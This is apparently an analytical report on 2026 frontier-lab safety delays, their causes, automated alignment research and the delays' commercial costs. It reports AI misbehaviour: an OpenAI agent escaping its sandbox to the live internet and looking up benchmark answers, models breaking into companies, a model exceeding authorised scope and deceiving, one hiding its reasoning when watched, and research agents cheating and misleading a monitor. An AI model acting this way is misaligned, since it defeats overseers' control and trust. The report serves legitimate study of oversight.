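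The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The announcement could not have delayed the release by more than that, and may have delayed it by much less, because OpenAI had given no release date and some work had continued throughout. Customers who did not need advanced hacking skills got the model soon after launch. OpenAI limited those skills to a small group of testers and planned to extend access later for defensive work.

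### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September, less than three weeks after Astra's launch, an OpenAI agent got onto the live internet during training. Its task was to identify a person from biographical clues, using a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It then guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a public test of web research, and looked for the answer in a stored copy of the test's data. It also found a gap in the filtering of web address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

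OpenAI stopped that run. Its safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded. The company then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps.

The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's summary of a later OpenAI post. There is no sign that customers lost access to Astra in the meantime. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

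OpenAI later disclosed a control that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop research jobs from producing further output without relying on each job to shut itself down. A lab with such a control can stop a single job quickly and may have less reason to halt everything at once.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September, while the halt was probably still in force, it confirmed that it would hold the model back. GPT-6.1 fell short on deception and on staying within the scope that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which made it more useful but also more likely to take unauthorised actions.

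Press reports called the decision a delay, a halt or a shelving, and OpenAI's policy executive later told British MPs that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 in November, so customers stayed on GPT-6 Astra for at most about two months longer than planned. A lab that abandons a version usually keeps much of the work, because the next version can reuse its pretrained model, training tasks and tests.

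Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, with restricted access at first. Twelve days earlier it had disclosed that a Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability. It did so only after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, KTVU reported. The restricted release is weak evidence that a safety result held back a model. The timing suggests caution about cybersecurity, but labs also stage releases to find faults or because they cannot yet serve everyone.

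### Anthropic's three delays in November

On 30 November Amodei announced three separate delays in one essay, and some news reports treated them as one.

The longest delay is to pretraining. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next-generation model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to make the model's weights harder to steal, and he said no incident had prompted the decision.

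Anthropic has also delayed models it had already trained. CNN's report, carried by Scripps News, said that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei confirmed this in an essay quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had recently paused general release, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

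Amodei gave no start or end date in that passage. The pause presumably either began after Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September or applies only to models more capable than those already on sale. Some of the three unreleased models that METR studied may be among those whose launches Anthropic delayed.

Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting how its staff could use the model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Such a delay can slow research on later models. The restrictions on Mythos Preview did not slow that research, because Anthropic's researchers could still use it.

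### The cases side by side

The last column of the table gives the main reason for each delay. "Gate" means a published rule required the lab to wait.

| Case (2026) | What the lab held back | Stated reason | Length | On sale meanwhile | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Wider access | Hacking ability | About two months, until Fable 5 | Other Claude models | Voluntary |
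| OpenAI's training pause, July–August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for deployment | Securing and monitoring training | Two weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Incident |
| OpenAI's largest training run, to 28 August | Start of the run | Evidence of alignment and working safeguards | Ten days to just over five weeks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Incident, then a new gate |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer | Some training of unreleased models | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests | Several weeks | Existing Claude models | Incident |
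| Meta's Muse model, announced in September | Release | Safety and security | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7 August–3 September | Parts of development and release, then full hacking ability | Critical level in cybersecurity | Up to 27 days; limits on hacking continued after launch | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gate |
| OpenAI's halt, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Gap in network controls | 11 days | GPT-6 Astra | Incident |
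| GPT-6.1 Astra, October | Release | Deception and exceeding authorised scope | Withheld; GPT-6.2 followed in November | GPT-6 Astra | Voluntary |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | Wider access | Unclear | Unclear | Earlier Gemini models | Unclear |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, autumn | General release | Misuse filters below standard | Open-ended | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Partly a gate |
| An Anthropic frontier model, autumn | Full internal use | Testing, monitoring and controls | Unclear | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Voluntary |
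| Anthropic's next model, November–January | Pretraining | Security and alignment | At least six weeks | Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Voluntary |

### Gates, incidents and voluntary delays

Astra is the only clear case in 2026 of a safety gate working as the lab had written it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company planned to release it. OpenAI applied the rule when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, three and a half weeks before it confirmed that it had.

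Anthropic's hold on general release comes close to an example of safety results holding back a frontier model. Under its policy, the company plans to keep filters on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, so a model whose filters do not work well enough should not go on general sale. But Amodei described a standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require, and the company sets that standard itself. It could have lowered the standard or sold the models only to vetted customers.

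GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. It failed the review that OpenAI gives every model before release, but no published threshold for deception or authorised scope required OpenAI to withhold it. Less cautious managers could have released it with a warning, given the same results. The table therefore lists the decision as voluntary, though OpenAI's staff may have felt bound by the review.

The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons and automated research, but not hacking, so its limits on Mythos Preview were probably voluntary too. Amodei described the pretraining delay as voluntary, although he announced it after a summer of break-ins. His statement that no incident triggered the delay may be true yet omit much of the background.

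The summer pauses and the September halt were responses to incidents, and they were the least planned because the labs learned only after a break-in that the safeguards they relied on had failed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he thought serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

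Some incidents led OpenAI to delay or stop training. After the summer, it held back its largest run until it had set new safety and security requirements, and it later began preparing safety cases for some runs. In September, it stopped training all its most capable models because one assumption in a safety case had failed. The safety case did not prevent the escape, but it recorded the assumptions OpenAI had been relying on, so the company could see at once which one had failed.

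### Whether the announced delays were real

A lab can gain from announcing a delay. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. The November announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Nolan reported that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and that days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei's essay also asked lawmakers to give regulators the power to slow the whole industry, and Anthropic's delay served as an example. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported, though other news may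 have contributed.

Outsiders also cannot check what would have happened without the delay. Anthropic had not published a November start date for pretraining, and OpenAI had given no launch date for Astra. A company whose engineers were already running late could announce a safety delay and lose little or nothing by it. This doubt matters most for the voluntary delays, where no outside evidence shows that the original date was real.

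Several delays became public late or through press reports, which did not flatter the labs. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra before the company confirmed it. Bloomberg described the delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet months after it happened. Anthropic waited several weeks to disclose its summer pause, although it could have claimed credit for caution at the start.

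That pause also shows how much a company's public statements can leave out. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 19 August, a day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks. If "several" means at least three, Anthropic's pause had probably begun before 19 August and may even have ended by then. Anthropic may have considered its pause narrower than OpenAI's, but readers of the August statement would have had no reason to suspect it.

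The evidence is strongest for the pauses that followed incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own about a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and outside groups, including the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, investigated it. Their work confirms why OpenAI paused, but not how long each training run was paused.

#### A shortage of computing power

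Some delays might hide a shortage of computing power, since a lab without enough chips for a training run could postpone it and cite safety. Limited releases might hide one too, because very large models are expensive to run and serving a few dozen organisations takes far fewer chips than serving everyone. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a shortage from a safety concern in the cases of Mythos Preview and Gemini 4 Argon.

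OpenAI's first steps in July fit a security problem better than a chip shortage. It stopped runs that could execute code or reach the internet, whatever their size, and then moved safety and alignment jobs to the new systems first. It also accepted monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches, which would make any shortage worse. The evidence from 1 September is less clear, because OpenAI had restarted its largest run while holding back smaller experiments. A company short of chips that cared most about its biggest model would probably have done the same.

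Anthropic's pretraining delay is the case that a chip shortage could most easily explain. Pretraining occupies a large cluster for weeks, and postponing it frees those chips to serve paying customers or run experiments. Anthropic is also setting up new computing systems that protect model weights better. If these were not ready in November, the company would have been waiting for both security and hardware.

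The company's staffing decisions, however, suggest that a chip shortage was not the main reason for the delay. The employees it moved indefinitely to safety and security work included people from its inference teams, who make models run on fewer chips, and several senior leaders are now following them. A company whose main problem was a chip shortage would want to keep its inference engineers where they were. The moves also make it less likely that the delay was only for publicity, because the lab could have postponed the run without taking so many people off the teams that build its models.

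#### Delays that nobody announced

The publicly known cases are not a representative sample. Labs have a reason to announce delays that make them look responsible and to keep quiet about those that reveal a weakness. When labs cut safety work short to meet a deadline, the public usually finds out only if staff talk to reporters, as they did about GPT-4o and o3. Zico Kolter also described two formal requests for delay in his testimony, and either may have held up a model that is missing from the table.

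## How much of the delay came from the pace of human researchers?

The pace of human researchers probably caused only a small part of the delay. Most of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic described during the delays of 2026 was security engineering, monitoring, and repairs to filters or training environments. Much less was research that waited for people to interpret results. Neither company has published a breakdown by task, so this judgement rests on their own descriptions of the work.

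### What the time went on

Most of the time in the pauses after incidents went to security engineering, such as moving jobs to safer systems and closing gaps in network controls. Engineers can test these repairs fairly quickly because they only need to check whether an agent can still get out. Someone still has to judge whether the search for gaps was thorough, but that takes less work than interpreting a model's behaviour.

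OpenAI's hold on its largest reinforcement learning run involved more research, since the company was testing smaller models for evidence of alignment. It used the time both to tighten security and to run more safety tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. OpenAI has not said which finished last. If the security work did, the pace of the tests did not add to the delay.

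The decision about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability depended heavily on people because experts led one of the main assessments. But OpenAI was also strengthening the model's protections during the same weeks.

The hardest research question about Astra, whether its safety tests could be trusted, did not delay its release. Testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, they told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Designing tests that a model cannot recognise might take researchers months. A lab that releases its model without waiting for them loses no time to slow research, but it takes a greater risk.

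OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its own researchers raised before the planned launch, KTVU reported, so human judgement was not slow in this case. Customers waited afterwards, while OpenAI worked on the next version. It is unclear how much of that work was research on deception and how much was ordinary training.

#### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic delayed pretraining both to protect the weights and to improve alignment, and its public statements give a rough idea of how the two purposes compare. Its share prospectus, filed about five weeks before Amodei's November essay, mentioned a delay of more than a month and gave protecting the weights from theft as the only reason, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out.

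If security alone required more than a month, faster alignment research could have shortened a six-week delay by less than two weeks, and perhaps not at all. This estimate is loose because a risk warning to investors doesn't have to list every reason for a decision, and Anthropic may have added the alignment work later.

Much of the other work is engineering too. Anthropic now requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on tightly restricted clusters, according to Mynavi News (2026), a Japanese news site. It is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, written with Claude's help, and plans to move more research into secure environments, Mathur reported. For alignment, the company is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. People have to judge which tasks reward bad behaviour, but much of the work is repair that AI can help with.

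The misuse filters that delayed Anthropic's newest models are harder to assess. Tech Trenches noted that the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. So Anthropic's filters were evidently good enough for those models and fell short only for more capable ones. Improving a filter can mean collecting more examples, training a larger classifier or finding a new way to recognise dangerous requests, and only the last is likely to depend much on researchers' insight.

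| Delay (2026) | What the time went on | Research that waited on human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, wider access | Outside organisations repairing their software | None known |
| OpenAI's training pause | Securing and attacking training environments; monitoring | Probably little |
| OpenAI's largest training run | Security; behaviour tests on smaller models | Some, but the share is unknown |
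| Anthropic's training pause | Blocking escape attempts; cutting off internet traffic | Probably little |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking assessments; stronger protections | Some, alongside other work |
| OpenAI's September halt | Repairing and attacking network controls | Probably little |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear; GPT-6.2 followed | Unknown |
| Anthropic's general releases | Better misuse filters | Unknown |
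| Anthropic's limited internal deployment | Testing, monitoring and controls | Unknown |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Weight security; alignment; training environments and data | Probably less than two of the six weeks |
| Meta's Muse model and Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | Unknown |

Security work also depends on people, so a lab short of security engineers will be slow whether humans or AI direct its research. A rival that automated its safety research would still need to make the same repairs.

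### Could AI have done the research faster?

AI agents can already fix some known alignment problems much faster than people can. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that, with minimal human help, reduced failures such as sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) evaluates agents on ten kinds of failure and compares them with human researchers on seven.

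#### How the study worked

Chen and colleagues built their automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a way to retrain a small open model and wrote a short paper explaining it. A separate copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking before the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agent then received a score and started again, with access to the other agents' results.

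The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions in training. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. They combined the results of three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third would score 40 per cent (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1), compared with 57 per cent under an ordinary average. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

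| Failure | Share of the gap closed | Hours to beat the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination (unsupported claims) | 40% | No human ideas |
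| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The best methods also reduced each failure on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In most cases they also worked in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, so the result depended on people choosing a good range of tests.

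#### The comparison with people

The 28 human researchers averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

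Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted one idea each time and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result is inflated because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and some attempts score well by luck. The agents' time was counted from their first idea, which leaves out the survey of published research, and five agents worked at once. Researchers at frontier labs may also be stronger than the volunteers and have more time and resources.

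The size of Claude's advantage over human researchers depends on whether it is measured against their average proposal or their best. On deception, Anthropic reports that the six human proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while Claude closed 85 per cent on average over several runs. But Claude's best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

The agents have a clearer advantage on cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, not counting the chips that trained the models, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

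Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. People had already chosen the failures, checked the benchmarks and set the rules for both groups. On problems of this kind, a lab could therefore let agents choose the method while people choose the questions and make the final judgement, with little loss of speed.

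#### A production model

In the study's most relevant experiment for a release schedule, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Anthropic's slightly more capable Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only write training data, and it had to improve all ten behaviours together. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one closed 65 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, after full alignment training, had closed 72 per cent.

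The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic described as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favours Sonnet, because Sonnet optimised the model against Petri, which the researchers then used to compare the results. Anthropic's procedure also has to handle many more behaviours than the ten in the study. Still, if a lab found one of these problems late in development, a first attempt at fixing it might take days instead of weeks.

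### Would a gate accept the results?

The labs' rules leave approval to people, so an AI agent's word would not be enough to pass a safety review. At Anthropic in 2025, high-risk cases went as far as the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Automated research can produce evidence sooner, but human reviewers still have to decide whether to believe it.

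The study made some of that checking easier. Each agent had to finish its paper before it saw any results, so it could not invent an explanation afterwards. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could rerun, but a reviewer would mainly need to examine the method the lab wanted to use. That might take a few days for each failure, whether a person or an agent found the method.

A reviewer would also have to consider cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent), none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated the benchmarks, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fit more than one group.

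The monitor that looked for cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the AI researchers. Anthropic was "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. If a later model did not, people would have to check more of the work themselves, which would use up some of the time that automation had saved.

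A larger obstacle is that the agents can improve only what a benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and cite Anthropic's report on Claude's break-ins at three organisations. Before those incidents, an automated researcher would have had no score to raise on that kind of behaviour, so someone had to notice the problem and decide that it mattered.

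The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study therefore leaves open whether a model would stay aligned as training continued, a question raised by OpenAI's largest training run. The researchers did not measure every ability that a fix might damage, either. For example, a fix that made GPT-6.1 Astra less persistent could have passed the study's capability checks and still disappointed customers.

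Automated research might deserve less weight at a gate when the questions are harder. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and others, who argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that people struggle to supervise, because their mistakes can go unnoticed. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark to decide whether a fix worked, but no benchmark can settle whether a model is hiding its intentions.

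Staff at the labs disagree about questions that better scores would not settle. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, that many staff at the two companies have stopped believing it is safe to release the strongest models they have in-house. Some debate whether to keep future models internal, and others whether to train them at all. Raising a deception score from 65 to 72 per cent in a weekend would probably persuade few of the doubters.

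### Moving people and computing power

Labs have found ways to speed up safety work without giving the decisions to AI. Anthropic, for example, moved dozens and then more than 100 technical staff, some of them team leaders, to safety work. OpenAI reportedly shifted 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to safety.

Anthropic moved engineers from its training and inference teams, which suggests that its main shortage was of engineers rather than experienced alignment researchers. These engineers can repair training environments, secure clusters and build monitoring systems, but they are less obviously suited to deciding whether a model is deceiving its developers.

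These transfers take staff away from capability work, and a team leader may take longer to replace than a team member. Some capability research continued at Anthropic, which kept doing small-scale research and development during the pretraining delay, according to Mynavi News. The repairs may also make up for part of the lost capability work, because better training environments can make a model more useful as well as safer.

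Cotra's calculation of research speed gives a rough idea of how much losing computing power would slow research. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, losing a tenth of that computing power would slow the improvement of algorithms by about 5 per cent, and losing a twentieth would slow it by about 2.5 per cent. The slowdown would be larger if OpenAI measured its shift as a share of all its computing power but took it entirely from capability experiments. It would be smaller if some of the shifted computing power came from chips that had been serving customers, though OpenAI might then lose sales.

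A lab that automated its safety research would need fewer staff but would still need the chips. It might need more of them, because agents run many more experiments than people do.

### What limits the speed of safety research

#### People

Researchers who build automated agents say people are the bottleneck. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that they had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them. Their agents did better than human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Chen and colleagues blame a slow cycle in which a person proposes a method, runs the experiment, and checks that it works elsewhere without making the model less capable.

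Their results support this view for problems that a benchmark can define, but few of the known delays of 2026 came from such problems. Agents like theirs might have shortened the alignment work on GPT-6.1 Astra or on Anthropic's next model, though they would have done little to fix a leaking network filter.

#### Computing power and engineering

Experiments can also take so long that it hardly matters whether people or AI agents design them. Chen and colleagues expect automated alignment research to slow down on harder failures, some of which may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their agents could try about 150 ideas because each took half an hour to train. If each had taken two days, five agents in parallel would have needed 60 days to try them all. People would wait just as long for each run, although good researchers might need fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues suggest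 training a model to predict which ideas will work, so that a lab runs long experiments only for the most promising ones.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has reportedly said that safety now limits the company's development as much as computing power does, and that its alignment work is already running at maximum speed. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), Pachocki argued in September that no lab should keep scaling up its models at maximum speed. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its agents did 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

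These remarks suggest that alignment research is still limited even with plentiful agents, and that scaling would have to slow for it to catch up. They don't show whether the limit is people, chips or the time experiments take. Pachocki also has an interest in showing that OpenAI is doing all it can.

#### Time for people to study the model

Waiting periods, by contrast, are meant to give human researchers time to understand a model before it helps build the next one. Amodei argued in September for slowing capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic's 14-day wait gives its researchers time to examine a new model's properties, according to Mynavi News. Faster research would let them learn more in that time, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

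The wait fails its purpose if staff use the time for something else. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic watches how staff use the new model. Its author compares the wait to the written rules he gives his coding agents. One agent twice ignored a rule he had put in capital letters. Amodei's proposals for independent evaluators inside the labs would answer part of this objection if the evaluators could see which jobs used the new model.

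Human judgement may also account for a larger share of future delays than it did in 2026. A secure cluster, a monitoring system or an emergency stop takes months to build, and a lab can then reuse it for the next model. But someone has to judge alignment again for each new model.

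## What does a delay cost a lab in capability, revenue and customers?

A delay of several weeks can lose a lab first place in the rankings, because few models stay there much longer. It does lasting harm to the lab's capability only if it also delays later models. Lost sales are harder to measure, but Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in a quarter when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

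### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research institute, records which model has scored highest on its Capabilities Index and for how long. GPT-4 led for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, according to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder. Between then and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the longest run after GPT-4, at just over three months.

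Epoch also estimates that the best score rises by about 15 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds about 1.7 points (15 × 6 / 52). If a new leader arrives about every seven weeks, it beats the old one by two points on average, slightly more than six weeks of progress. Amodei thinks American labs are at most a few months apart, which allows for bigger gaps. A lab three months ahead would lead by nearly four points and could lose six weeks without losing the lead.

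Suppose a lab's new model would have led for seven weeks before a rival's launch. If the lab releases it six weeks late and the rival keeps to its date, the model leads for one week. With the same delay, a model that would have led for five weeks never leads. Once both models are out, the lab is in the same position as it would have been without the delay, because it has the same model on sale.

Epoch tracks individual models, so a lab that replaces its own leading model stays ahead longer than either model does. The index also measures general ability, while many customers pay mainly for one skill, such as coding. The rate of 15 points a year may now be too low. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If the whole frontier sped up that much, six weeks of progress would be about 3.3 points.

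### Which delays slow the next model

A lab that finishes a model and releases it late loses sales, but its researchers can use the model in the meantime, as Anthropic's did with Claude Mythos Preview. Work on the next model continues at full speed.

A lab that withholds a model altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, loses the revenue the model would have added before its successor arrived. For GPT-6.1, that was at most about two months of extra sales. A withheld model can still help build the next one if staff can use it safely. But if the fault that stopped the release also makes the model risky inside the lab, as deception might, researchers lose its help too.

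#### Late internal use

Anthropic relies heavily on its own models. In September, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), up from more than 80 per cent in May. But when staff have to wait for a new model they still have the old one, so they lose only the difference between the two. If research moves at pace *a* with the old model and pace *b* with the new one, a wait of *d* days sets the lab back by:

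setback = d × (1 − a / b)

Anthropic's estimates of its pace of progress rose in the autumn from at least 1.5 times the earlier pace to about 1.7 times. If a single new model had caused that whole rise, the company's 14-day wait would have set its research back by about a day and a half. A 90-day wait, the top of Amodei's recommended range, would have set it back by about 11 days. A lab that waits with every frontier model is set back each time.

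A delay sets a lab back further as models do more of the research. If a new model doubled the pace of research, delaying its use would set the lab back by half the length of the delay, and if it made research many times faster, by almost the full length. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company makes "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, the core of its business plan and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, delays would set Anthropic back the most just as its plan began to succeed.

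#### Late pretraining

Postponing pretraining delays everything that depends on the new base model, from reinforcement learning to release. A lab does not lose all of that time, because its algorithms keep improving while it waits. In the example year in Anthropic's safety policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple. At that rate, six weeks of algorithmic improvement would make a training run about 14 per cent more efficient, as if the lab had 14 per cent more chips. The late model would be better than the one the lab had planned, by enough to make up about half of a six-week delay.

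The lab would recover more if new chips also arrived during the wait. If it had to do some of the safety work before release anyway, doing that work first would also shorten a later delay.

| Delay | What the lab loses | Effect on later models | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late release | Sales until the launch | None, if staff can use the model | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Withheld model | Extra sales until a successor arrives | None, unless staff can't use it either | GPT-6.1 Astra |
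| Late internal use | Some of the new model's help with research | Slower, by a fraction of the wait at today's speeds | An Anthropic frontier model in the autumn |
| Late pretraining | Part of the head start on the next generation | Later, by up to the whole delay | Anthropic's next-generation model |

Slow safety research therefore does less damage when it delays a release than when it delays an equally important training run. Labs added most of their new conditions for training in 2026.

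### What a late model costs in sales

Outsiders can use Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, and the amendment filed a week later to estimate the sales a delay puts at risk. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic said that each new version of Claude had boosted sales, and that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80 per cent of the last quarter's revenue.

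The 80 per cent figure overstates how much Anthropic depends on new models. Customers who already pay for Claude tend to move to the latest version, so new models would account for most revenue even if they attracted no extra spending.

Anthropic's growth rate gives a better estimate of what a delay would cost. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which is growth of about 3 per cent a week. If a delay had pushed all of that growth back by six weeks, revenue for the quarter would have been about 16 per cent, or $2.75 billion, lower. The loss from delaying one model would usually be smaller, since the old model stays on sale and customers keep finding new uses for it. It could be larger if customers left and did not come back.

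Losing sales would sharply reduce profit because many of the costs are fixed. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, and $69.8 billion of that, or about $1.3 billion a week, falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If sales had been $2.75 billion lower and costs the same, Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter would have been about $3.3 billion instead of $567 million. The company could have covered the larger loss, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

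Delaying a training run can also save money. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than multi-year contracts. A company that pays extra for chips at short notice probably has too few. It could serve more customers or rent less by postponing a training run.

Prices also fall during a delay. Morningstar, an investment research firm, calculated that the cost of processing a fixed amount of text with AI of a given performance level fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in autumn 2026. At a steady rate, that is a fall of about a fifth every six weeks. A lab that releases a model late therefore has to charge less for it, unless the model is so much better than its rivals that the lab can still charge a premium.

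Anthropic warned investors that its models might improve more slowly than those of rivals with fewer safety constraints, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The company also warned that differences between advanced models may narrow. If they do, a lab that is a few weeks behind will lose fewer customers over quality, and price will matter more.

### Weaker models in the third quarter

Anthropic's third quarter gives some idea of what happens when a lab's models fall behind, whatever the reason. Revenue growth slowed from about 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the amount of revenue added fell from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, linked the slowdown with the company's return to an operating loss.

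Mowshowitz attributed much of the slowdown to the models, and wrote that people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. How much the slowdown cost Anthropic depends on how fast its revenue would otherwise have grown. If revenue would have risen by as many dollars as in the second quarter, the company lost $1.4 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue. If revenue would have grown by 145 per cent again, it lost more than $11 billion, but very few companies could keep up that rate for another quarter.

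Astra went on sale only on 3 September, so it can explain little of the slowdown in those three months. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80 per cent in July, which may have drawn customers away from Claude. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20 per cent in September, which lowered revenue for the same amount of use. And if Anthropic was short of chips, it could not have sold much more even with the best model available.

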